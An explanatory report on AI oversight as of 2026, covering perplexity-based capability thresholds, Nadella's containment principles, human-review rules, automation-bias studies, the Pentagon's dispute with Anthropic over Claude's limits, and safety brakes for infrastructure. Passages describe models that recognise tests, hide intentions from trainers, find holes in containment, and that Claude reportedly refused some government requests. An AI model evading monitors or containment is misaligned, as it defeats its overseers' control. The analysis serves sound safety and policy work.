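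OpenAI gives no figure for any threshold in its proposal and doesn't say who would judge a developer's evidence. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that the company leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments might play. OpenAI wants common standards so that cautious developers don't fall behind, and cites the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in September. This is a good argument for coordination, but it also means the proposal will have little effect until competitors accept it.

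Altman and Brockman come closest to a promise on OpenAI's own behalf when they write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. They don't say how to tell when a developer faces that choice.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

Thresholds need a scale, and OpenAI proposes to base one on perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. It calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The tester checks how much probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a passage of *n* tokens:

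perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model gave the correct tokens in a four-token passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256. The fourth root of that is 1/4, and the reciprocal of 1/4 is the perplexity, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

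OpenAI reports the logarithm of this number, also called cross-entropy loss, on text it kept out of training. In natural logarithms, the two models above would score about 1.39 and 0.69.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that modern AI mostly draws on one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of text, and that progress in this process is the key to understanding progress in AI. Later stages of training bring out what the predictor can do. Free Press Journal gives the scores at which OpenAI has seen new abilities appear. The middle column converts these scores to perplexity, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual for this measure.

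| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4, productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | After an upgrade, a run of groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | More new capabilities expected, of unknown kinds |

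Pachocki stresses that nobody could easily have foreseen which abilities would appear at which score, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones. This counts both for and against his proposal. With a threshold at 0.70, a developer would know when to stop and look, but not what to look for. Tests for particular dangers, however, find only the dangers that somebody thought of.

A limit based on perplexity would also catch a case that a limit on computing power would miss, in which a developer finds a more efficient training method and builds a stronger model with the same number of chips. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a commentator who makes this point. Mowshowitz himself considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several.

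The main objection, which Pachocki raises himself, is that values are hard to compare between laboratories. Mint's *Explained* quotes him explaining that developers use different test sets and train on different mixtures of data. For instance, computer code is full of repeated patterns, so a test set with a lot of code will usually give a lower score than one of poetry.

Models also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two laboratories test their models on the same page, and both models give the whole page the same probability, with a natural logarithm of −90. The first model splits the page into 100 tokens and the second into 120, so the first has a loss of 90/100, or 0.90, per token and the second 90/120, or 0.75. On OpenAI's scale, that is the difference between GPT-4 and a model producing groundbreaking mathematics, even though the two laboratories' models predict the page equally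 well.

Laboratories could remove this distortion by dividing by the number of characters instead. They would still have to agree on a test set and keep it out of their training data. Pachocki believes developers can find transferable ways to compare models if they make transparency a goal. For now, outsiders can't check even OpenAI's own figures, which come from the company's internal code, according to an InfoCom report citing TechCrunch.

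Companies normally want their models to look capable. Under a common limit, however, a company whose model was close to the limit would want a worse score, and could get one by choosing a harder test set.

Even with an agreed test set, a perplexity limit would have other weaknesses. Chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a developer could stay within the limit and still build something much more powerful. Nobody knows the lowest possible score either, because some text is inherently unpredictable. Pachocki expects that as models approach this floor, smaller improvements in the score will bring larger leaps in intelligence. If he is right, thresholds set at equal intervals would allow a larger gain in intelligence at each step.

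The scale has no human reference point, so a score of 0.70 doesn't show how a model compares with an engineer or a team of engineers. That is a drawback in a proposal about how far AI should be allowed to exceed people. Perplexity could help set the points at which developers stop to test monitorability, but the limit relative to people would need another measure.

### Nadella's case for containment

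In a post on X on 10 October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat powerful models as "insider risks", much as they already guard against employees with wide access to their systems. Financial Express' *'Insider risks': Microsoft CEO demands kill switch mechanism for advanced AI models* quotes his reasoning that models aren't necessarily malicious, but any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised. NDTV's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Calls For 'Emergency Brake' On Advanced AI* quotes his conclusion: "We must assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start."

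Nadella wants to separate the supply of intelligence from authority over it. Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls* gives the example of a model that can recommend a transaction but can't approve it or carry it out. Clubic's *l'IA ne doit pas rester une boite noire* traces the idea to a 1970s security principle that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with the mechanisms that control its permissions.

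NDTV Profit's *AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats* (2026) sets out Nadella's seven principles. A water utility might apply them roughly as follows to an agent that proposes pump settings. The utility decides which data the agent can read and which settings it can change. A separate program enforces those limits, and the agent can't edit that program or grant itself new permissions. Every meaningful action leaves a record that people can read and the agent can't alter. A different model, or some independent mechanism, checks any proposal with serious consequences. The utility keeps testing the whole arrangement, including with simulated attacks, and the agent has no control over the evidence. An authorised person can pause or stop the agent mid-task. If something goes wrong, the utility promptly tells those affected.

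Nadella also insists on readable chains of thought, but doesn't think they are enough, because developers can't yet ensure that a model's written reasoning faithfully describes how it reached its answer. He doesn't want companies to rely on models watching one another either. Business Today's *Satya Nadella flags ‘black box’ AI risks* explains his phrase "nested black boxes" as an opaque model that runs inside an opaque control system while another opaque model monitors it.

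This moves much of the responsibility from the developer to the organisation that uses the model. A utility that buys a model from a famous laboratory would still have to limit the model's access itself, and could not cite the laboratory's rules as a defence if something went wrong. The argument also suits the commercial interests of a company that sells both security software and AI.

The Vanguard USA's *Nadella says AI models need an emergency brake* notes that the post was a personal statement, with no product, company policy or timetable attached. On 17 November, Microsoft (2026) took a more concrete step by announcing an AI Transparency Initiative with more than 40 organisations. They plan to develop open standards for AI systems whose behaviour others can verify, and Microsoft will build the work into its own AI products. Microsoft executive Hayete Gallot said that effective security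 controls require "greater transparency into the model itself". This qualifies Nadella's argument, because controls outside a model work better when they have some information about what is happening inside it.

### What each approach takes for granted

Developers who train a model to accept control assume that it will also do so in situations the training didn't cover. The advantage is that the model keeps this disposition wherever it is used. If a well-trained agent finds a security gap that nobody knew about, it won't exploit it. But developers judge the result mainly by watching the model's behaviour, and a model that recognises a test can behave well just until the test ends. Pachocki expects models to recognise tests more often. Someone with a copy of the model's files may also be able to remove the disposition with further training.

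Containment can work whatever the model wants, provided its guards have found and closed every route out. This becomes harder as models improve, particularly at finding software flaws, because the barriers are also software. Nadella accepts that more advanced models will need more advanced containment but does not specify the technology. The barriers also have to be in place early enough. The Czech report *Nadella z Microsoftu chce, aby šla AI kdykoli vypnout* (volny.centrum.cz) notes that his proposal is aimed mainly at deployed systems, whereas the breaches of summer 2026 happened during testing. The principle could also cover testing, but the laboratory would have to apply it to itself, and the customer's controls would come too late.

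Pausing an agent can come too late, because it can send an email or change a record before anyone reads the log, and pausing it doesn't undo the action. Containment also has to let some output through for the model to be useful. If a contained model recommends a harmful change to pump settings and persuades an engineer to approve it, the harm happens even though every barrier worked as designed. Preventing this depends more on the model's honesty than on its permissions.

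Companies can use both approaches, and Microsoft intends to. Its draft code forbids models to widen their own access, while Nadella wants systems in which they couldn't do so if they tried. The benefit of combining the two approaches depends on how often they fail at the same time. Suppose training fails in one task in a thousand and containment in one in a hundred. If the failures are unrelated, both fail in only one task in 100,000. But a model capable of hiding bad intentions from its trainers may also be capable of finding a hole in its containment. In the worst case, containment fails every time training does, and both fail in one task in a thousand, the same failure rate as with training alone.

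## When must a person make the decision?

Training and containment limit what a model can do, but they don't specify which decisions a person has to make. Developers cover that in their usage policies. Customers accept these rules when they take on the product and can lose access if they break them. Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced new versions of their policies in November 2026.

### What developers require of their customers

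Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers everyone who uses its Claude models, including customers who do so through a cloud provider. The current version took effect on 12 November, according to *Anthropic API usage policy* by ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents automatically. Anthropic treats AI recommendations about a particular person as high-risk in 11 areas: legal advice, medicine, finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education, access to health care, public benefits, and legal status and adjudication.

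In these areas, a qualified person with authority to change the recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before anyone relies on it or carries it out. The reviewer must have the training or experience to judge the output, and a licence if the law requires one for the work. The reviewer remains responsible for the result, and the customer must tell the person affected that AI was involved. If a bank uses Claude to assess a mortgage application, for example, someone who understands lending must read the assessment before the bank turns the applicant down.

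Anthropic waives human review for some decisions that are entirely in the person's favour. Where the law allows, an insurer can pay a claim in full on Claude's recommendation alone, but a person must review a decision to pay only half. The rules also exempt internal summaries and analysis that are not the final recommendation, though a summary that omits an applicant's best qualification may determine the outcome before the reviewer starts reading.

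Anthropic requires a person "on the loop" when equipment acts on Claude's output without human approval and could injure someone. This means a qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment or a separate controller must also enforce limits such as speed and pressure.

These rules now apply to anyone who uses Claude for a high-risk recommendation. Anthropic's 2025 *Usage policy update* had limited the high-risk requirements to output that reaches consumers and excluded dealings between businesses.

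OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, bar customers from automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The 12 areas overlap heavily with Anthropic's but also include critical infrastructure, migration and the safety components of products. A November 2025 copy of the policies used "decisions" instead of "actions". OpenAI now defines actions to include transactions and submissions. The change extends the rule to things an agent does that might not count as decisions, such as filing a form or closing a valve.

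OpenAI is less specific about the review itself. It requires a licensed professional's involvement when a customer offers tailored advice that needs a licence, but it doesn't otherwise say who must review an action or how closely. Its policy also has no general rule that customers must tell people when AI contributed to a high-stakes decision about them. For ChatGPT's agent, OpenAI's *Using Operator in line with our policies* sets the even looser condition of human "involvement".

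Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI required human supervision of automated decisions that could seriously harm people's rights in areas such as employment and housing. Amazon's cloud division has asked customers to provide appropriate human oversight when they use its AI services for consequential decisions.

Some uses are banned no matter how carefully a person reviews them. Anthropic doesn't allow customers to use Claude to make or suggest decisions about whom to arrest, charge or sentence, and it bans work on weapons, including targeting. OpenAI bans social scoring and predictions of crime based solely on someone's traits or profile. National security work requires OpenAI's approval.

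Anthropic may agree on different restrictions with some government customers, and OpenAI grants exceptions case by case to approved partners. An army or police force may therefore be working under terms that nobody outside the agreement has seen, even though its decisions are among the most serious that either policy covers.

### What European law asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which does not yet apply, addresses human oversight through the design of high-risk systems. It aims to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use the system as intended or misuse it in ways the maker could reasonably have foreseen. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the setting and how much the system does by itself.

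To understand the limits of a system that ranks job applicants, for example, the recruiter who oversees it might need to know that its training data contained few people with foreign degrees. Monitoring it would include noticing if it suddenly began to reject everyone from one college. To guard against automation bias, the recruiter might read some of the low-ranked applications in full. The recruiter must also be able to put one of those applicants through anyway, or stop using the ranking. Another article of the Act requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

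These requirements cover what overseers know and can do, but the Act sets no minimum for how many bad recommendations they must catch. An employer could train its recruiters, warn them about over-reliance and give them a working reject button, and still find that they rarely use it.

### How often reviewers catch mistakes

In experiments on automation bias, researchers usually give people deliberately wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced 46 per cent.

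Training in AI may not be enough either. In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 AI-trained doctors in Pakistan six written cases, along with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors averaged 73 per cent for diagnostic accuracy, against 85 per cent for the others. Both studies show that a qualified reviewer can miss many of an AI's mistakes, though neither shows that doctors do worse with AI than without it.

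Reviewing an agent means giving many small approvals instead of making a few large judgements. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked its user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93 per cent. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention.

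If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To find out whether users would notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and gave them a coding task. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. One permission request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run.

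Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the dangerous command. Testers refused about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which an automated classifier reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

By Anthropic's counts, having a person review the commands the classifier allowed would also have added little. The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught only six of those. Adding human review would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

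The testers worked in an artificial environment with no code of their own to lose, so they might have taken more care at their own company. Anthropic was also studying its own product, and has a commercial interest in agents that can work for hours without interruption. Its evidence from real use is consistent with the test but weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so they may have used each for different kinds of work.

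In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. In this mode, a classifier can block actions, and decisions return to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This division makes sense if users review those few changes with the attention they save on the rest.

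### Four hundred alerts in a shift

An operator at a water utility who had to accept or reject 400 AI-generated alerts in an eight-hour shift would have 72 seconds for each if they did nothing else. Breaks and the handover to the next shift might take an hour, and other duties half of the remaining time. That would leave three and a half hours, or about 32 seconds for each alert. The alerts wouldn't arrive evenly either. If a storm set off 60 of them in ten minutes, the operator would have ten seconds for each.

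Suppose it takes five minutes to check an alert properly, by comparing it with an independent reading and perhaps phoning someone at the pump. Checking all 400 alerts would take more than 33 hours, and the operator has time to check only 42.

If one alert in 11 is real, as in the earlier example of an accurate detector looking for rare faults, about 36 of the 400 alerts are real. A perfect ranking would put all 36 among the 42 that the operator checks. With no ranking, the operator would find about four. The operator's diligence matters much less here than how well the utility chooses which alerts to send.

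### A customer that contested the rule

The US Defense Department disputed Anthropic's right to set any limits on military use. The department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. That September, it demanded access to the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

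On 4 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the Defense Department, which also began removing it from its own systems.

Anthropic argued that today's models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement. The department argued that commanders couldn't be sure Claude would perform a lawful task when they needed it, though officials did not accuse Anthropic of secretly tampering with the model. *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), from the conservative opinion site PJ Media, reports that Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments and intercepted material that described violence.

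The courts have split, partly because the two laws differ. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down one designation and found that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

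Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered authorised and necessary. The judges saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depends on a company's conduct, not its motive, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in her dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

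Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority had applied a law aimed at hostile foreign actors to ordinary contractors. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, before the court had decided, Morse (2026) judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely, based on the court's past record.

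The department has a fair point that a military can't plan around software that may refuse an order. But Anthropic had stated its two limits openly, and a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can normally buy elsewhere. The designation went further by stopping other companies from using Claude in their defence work. If the ruling stands, any developer that sells to the US military has to weigh the risk of a similar designation before it insists on human involvement.

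OpenAI defines the human role more loosely in its Principles for National Security Partnerships. It wants human judgement to be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal", and warns that reviewers may defer to a system or have no time to assess its output. But it doesn't require "a human decision on every discrete system action". People must make informed decisions about the conditions of use, such as the type of target, the area and the duration. Under that wording, a commander might approve a type of vehicle as a target in one district for one night and leave the system to pick out each one. OpenAI promises closer scrutiny of such uses.

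### What is known about the Maven strikes

Both of Anthropic's limits would have allowed AI to recommend targets for a person to approve. The US military says it used AI this way in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* quotes the military's statement of 11 March: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

The main system was Maven, a targeting and command platform from the software company Palantir. Officials said it identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely worked as programmed and that the people behind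 them may have been unable to keep up.

A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that isn't how long anyone spent on each target, because many people worked in parallel and the military had drawn up targets before the war.

One of the first day's targets was the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The school stood on land that an Iranian naval unit had once occupied, and US records still listed it as a military site. NDTV's *Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped* summarises a Bloomberg investigation, which found that the site was entered into Maven with that label and that Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. An analyst had noted the change of use in 2019, but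 the note never reached the people choosing targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

Accounts differ on how much the AI contributed. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, from March, relied on sources who blamed human error. Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) summarises their claim that analysts had missed changes visible in satellite images. Bloomberg later reported that Pentagon investigators had found flawed intelligence, outdated images and an over-reliance on AI. In all three accounts, people failed to correct an old record, but the accounts differ on whether Maven made those people less likely to check it.

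The fault in Minab was an out-of-date label, and a reviewer who checked Maven's recommendation against the same record would have found that the two agreed. Maven's accuracy at recognising objects is therefore probably irrelevant, although Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which the system identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent.

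David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, told NDTV that he believed a human had made the decision with AI's help. He may well be right, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. It hasn't made public who approved the strike, what evidence they saw, how long they had or how many of Maven's recommendations reviewers turned down. Those facts would show whether the approval was a real decision. Both houses of Congress have drafted provisions to force the report's release.

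### Making review worth having

Companies can start by asking people fewer and better-chosen questions. Claude Code's users reject only 3 per cent of requests to run a command, but 39 per cent of the plans that Claude proposes before it starts work. Some of the rejected plans must be more a matter of taste than of danger, but the difference suggests that people engage with a proposal when it is large enough to have an opinion about. Anthropic also saves reviewers' attention by not requiring review of favourable insurance and benefit decisions, because a mistake there seldom hurts the person concerned.

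Reviewers then need enough time and something to check the AI's advice against. The utility in the example could limit its operator to 42 alerts a shift and hire more people if the ranking kept producing more than that. It could also have operators record their own view before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of such designs on 199 people. The designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so a company that chooses software by user satisfaction will tend to pick a less effective design.

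A reviewer needs independent information as much as time. In the Minab case, a target reviewer needed a recent image or the 2019 note, and more time with the old record would not have helped. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation, which is hard if everything on the screen comes from the machine.

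A reviewer must also be able to refuse in practice. Formal authority to refuse means little if each refusal needs a written justification while an approval takes one click, or if managers count refusals against an employee's output. Where it is safe to wait, an unanswered request should lapse, because approving it by default in effect leaves the decision to the AI whenever staff are busy.

The company can measure whether any of this works, much as Anthropic did with its testers. Airports already test baggage screeners by adding images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags. The utility could add two false recommendations to each shift, with a safeguard to prevent any from reaching a pump. After 50 shifts it would have 100 results. If operators had caught 80, the true rate would probably lie between about 71 and 87 per cent. The utility would also need to count how often operators rejected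 good recommendations, since someone who rejected everything would catch every false one. If operators caught only 14 of the 100, about the same rate as the programmers, the utility should stop counting operators' approval as a safeguard until it had changed the job.

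## How can AI that runs a power grid or water system be stopped safely?

An operator who reviews four hundred alerts in a shift will miss some bad ones, and AI that adjusts pumps or breakers by itself may do so without anyone's approval. Equipment that can hurt people therefore also needs a safety brake, a separate mechanism that slows, disconnects or stops the AI when the AI behaves in unintended ways. Microsoft has asked governments since 2023 to require these brakes. A brake is harder to build than an off switch because water and electricity have to keep flowing after the AI stops.

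### Microsoft's proposal

In its May 2023 blueprint, *Governing AI*, Microsoft argued that AI in charge of critical infrastructure needs an equivalent of the brake that stops a lift from falling when its cable breaks. The public distrusted lifts until 1854, when Elisha Otis cut the cable of his own lift above a crowd in New York and the brake caught it.

It excluded low-risk tools such as customer service agents, and suggested four marks of an AI system that needs a brake:

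- It takes decisions or actions that affect large networked systems.
- It processes or directs physical inputs and outputs.
- It operates autonomously or semi-autonomously.
- It poses a significant risk of large-scale harm, whether physical, economic or environmental.

AI that sets the pumps for a city of a million people has all four marks, while AI that does this for a village of 300 probably lacks the last. A harder case is AI that only recommends pump settings to an operator who accepts nearly all of them. The operator formally makes the decision, so a utility could argue that the AI isn't autonomous and needs no brake. Microsoft offered the marks as a starting point for discussion and didn't settle such cases.

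It then asked governments to take four steps:

1. Define the class of high-risk AI systems that control critical infrastructure and need brakes.
2. Require developers to design the brakes in. The system must be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate if it behaves in unintended ways.
3. Ensure that operators test and monitor these systems in the setting where they will use them. Microsoft wanted it to be "provable" that people can stay in control at all times.
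4. Allow AI to control designated critical infrastructure only from licensed data centres.

The fourth step would give people a second point at which to intervene. Suppose AI in a distant data centre sends pump settings to a water utility. The first brake might be a program at the plant that rejects dangerous settings. If it failed, the data centre would need its own separate way to restore human control. Microsoft said that a utility could build its own facility and get it licensed instead of using a large cloud provider. But the blueprint also called for licensing the most powerful models, and GeekWire pointed out that such rules could protect established companies from competition. Few rivals could match the nearly 350 people Microsoft had working on AI governance.

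Most of the proposal is a request for new laws and doesn't bind Microsoft. The company's own promises in the blueprint include following NIST's framework for managing AI risks and having experts from outside the product team attack high-risk systems before release. But none of the four steps commits Microsoft to withhold AI from a power company that has no brake.

The blueprint is also inconsistent about who must build the brake. Its summary assigns the job to operators, but its detailed proposal assigns it to developers. The difference could determine whether a small utility buys a finished brake or has to design its own.

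### Brad Smith's renewed call

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in August 2023 that people must be able to "slow things down or turn things off" when an organisation automates critical infrastructure (Fortune, 2023). In February 2024 he compared the idea to the emergency brakes on buses and trains, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft president compares artificial intelligence to Terminator*.

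Smith returned to the idea in October 2026, in a series of interviews around an AI summit in Dublin. He wanted AI agents to have brakes, "especially for any AI that's running on critical infrastructure", according to NDTV's *Act With Urgency*. In 2023 he had described runaway AI as a prospect, but he now spoke of agents that "have escaped human control", as quoted in MyJoyOnline's *AI is less regulated than milk, says Microsoft president*. He welcomed the White House accord and said Microsoft would happily sign it, but he no longer thought voluntary promises were enough, because his concern was with less responsible companies.

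Reports differ on who would be able to stop an AI system. According to NDTV, it would be the users of AI agents. According to SMARTmania's Czech report *I mléko je regulovanější než AI, stěžuje si prezident Microsoftu*, it would be the companies that run the models and the cloud providers that host them. The SMARTmania report adds that Smith told ITV that governments should be able to switch AI systems off, just as they ground aircraft.

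These powers suit different emergencies. A plant operator can stop one system and see what happens to the equipment. A government could stop the same model at thousands of sites, which would be useful if a flaw in the model affected them all. But stopping AI while it is running a water system could be dangerous, like turning off an aircraft's engines in flight. Regulators avoid that danger when they ground an aircraft, because they only prevent its next take-off.

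Microsoft also supplies some controls. Its *Responsible AI in 2026* describes the Agent Control Specification, a tool that lets developers place controls at critical points in an agent's work. These controls could stop an agent before it sends a command, but the utility would still need a safeguard at the pump in case a harmful command got through.

### Why switching off can be dangerous

Headlines such as ITPro's *Right now, your washing machine is subject to more safety rules* call the mechanism for stopping AI a "kill switch". Suddenly stopping AI that runs a power grid or water system can cause harm, unlike stopping a lift, which is safe when it hangs still. On a power grid, supply has to match demand from second to second. If AI that manages several power stations stops and nothing replaces it, supply and demand drift apart, and automatic protection may start disconnecting customers.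 In a water system, stopping a large pump abruptly can send a pressure surge down the pipe that bursts it. If pressure then stays low, dirty groundwater can seep in through leaks.

Leaving everything as it was can be just as bad. If a brake disconnects the AI but leaves its last command in place, a pump that was filling a tower will keep running until the tower overflows. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance what each device should do when commands stop arriving. For example, a valve that releases chemicals should probably close, and one that supplies cooling water should probably open.

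The brake must also act early enough. Suppose a town's water tower must always hold at least one metre of water for firefighting. With the pump off, evening demand lowers the level by half a metre an hour, and an engineer needs two hours to reach the pump and start it by hand. So the brake must raise the alarm before the level falls below two metres. An alarm at 1.5 metres would be too late, even though the tower would still hold more than the minimum.

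*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) explains that a backup controller can rescue a system only from certain conditions, so the backup has to take over before the AI moves the system outside them. Engineers can calculate the boundary of those conditions for simple equipment. For complicated systems, they may have to settle for fixed limits on things like speed or position, which are easier to check but may stop the AI when it is doing no harm.

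### How a safe stop works

Nesti and colleagues used a design called Simplex, in which the AI normally runs the equipment because it performs best, though the designers don't trust it. A monitor checks the equipment and, if it detects danger, switches control from the AI to a much simpler controller. The team built one version for a balancing pendulum and another for a small rover, and in both cases the backup prevented failures caused by the AI. They kept the AI and the safety functions in isolated parts of the same chip, so that someone who hacked the AI's part would not automatically gain access to the safety functions.

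*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the backup doesn't have to do everything the AI does. A utility's AI might save money by pumping when electricity is cheap, while the backup just keeps the water level in the tower between three and five metres. The town would still have water, but it would pay more for electricity until the AI was working again.

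Returning control to the AI also needs care. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable. If the backup took over at 2 metres and handed control back at 2.1 metres, the AI might drain the tower again, and the pump could repeatedly start and stop. The usual remedy is a wide gap between the two thresholds. The utility could return control only after the level reached 4 metres and an engineer had found out what went wrong.

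**Limits on commands** can prevent many of these emergencies. The pump's own controller can reject any command that would raise the pressure too high or start the motor too often. It should also limit the total change over an hour or a day, because fifty small adjustments can do as much damage as one large one.

Such limits have to apply to the action, whatever the AI's reasons for it. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a test framework from the company Refiant and Imperial College London, gives the example of a model that correctly identifies a loss of cooling in a chemical reactor. Its proposed remedy could still break a procedure, rely on a suspect sensor or come too late. The framework rejects any proposal that fails a safety check, however well it does on the others, and "hold", "verify" and "escalate" can all be correct answers.

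Misra and colleagues also distinguish three levels of authority for an AI: giving advice only, proposing limited actions for a person to approve, and acting alone within fixed bounds. The AI's authority can shrink during an incident, such as when sensors become unreliable, but a request from the model isn't enough to expand it. A plant could use these levels to stop its AI in stages, first taking away its control of the pumps while still letting it give advice.

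**Independent sensors** help keep errors that mislead the AI from also affecting the system meant to stop it. CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, including vibration, temperature and their own senses. At the water tower, that could mean a separate float switch or a person who climbs up to check the water level.

Fallback may have several stages. For the power grid, *Assured autonomy* (2025) describes a range that starts with conservative redispatch, in which operators change how much each power station produces to leave a larger safety margin. This is followed by automatic protection and, in an extreme case, controlled load shedding, which cuts power to some customers to keep it on for the rest. Stopping AI safely on a grid could therefore include a deliberate blackout in some districts.

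The last resort is often manual control, which works only if staff still know how to run the system by hand. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. To maintain those skills, a utility could have each shift run the plant without AI once a month. But a utility that has replaced its night shift with AI may have nobody there to take over.

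### A working example at Google

In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), Google gave an unusually full description of an AI system that took direct control of cooling in several of its data centres. An earlier version had only made recommendations, but operators found that carrying them out took too much effort. The new version read thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicted how different actions would affect energy use and sent its choice to the data centre, which carried it out without waiting for a person.

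Google used eight safety mechanisms for an AI that controlled a building's cooling. The AI discarded any action it had little confidence in and checked the rest against limits set by the operators. The local control system then checked the commands against its own limits. The cloud-based AI and the building stayed in constant communication, and the system was monitored continuously for breaches of the safety limits. If a breach occurred, the system switched automatically and smoothly to a neutral state. Ordinary rules could run the cooling without AI, and operators could override the AI or turn it off at any time.

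Google gave up some possible savings by keeping the AI within a narrower range than the equipment allowed. The system still improved cooling efficiency by about 30 per cent within months.

The account comes from the company that built the system and includes no figures for how often the safeguards activated. Google was the developer, cloud provider and operator, so it could design all the parts to work together. A water utility that rents a model from one company and buys its controllers from another would need both companies to cooperate.

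### How often a brake fails

Suppose a utility's AI issues two unsafe commands a year, and its brake fails once in every 100 demands, meaning occasions when it has to act. These figures are only illustrative. If nothing causes both failures at once, the expected number of unprotected events is:

2 × 0.01 = 0.02 a year, or one in 50 years

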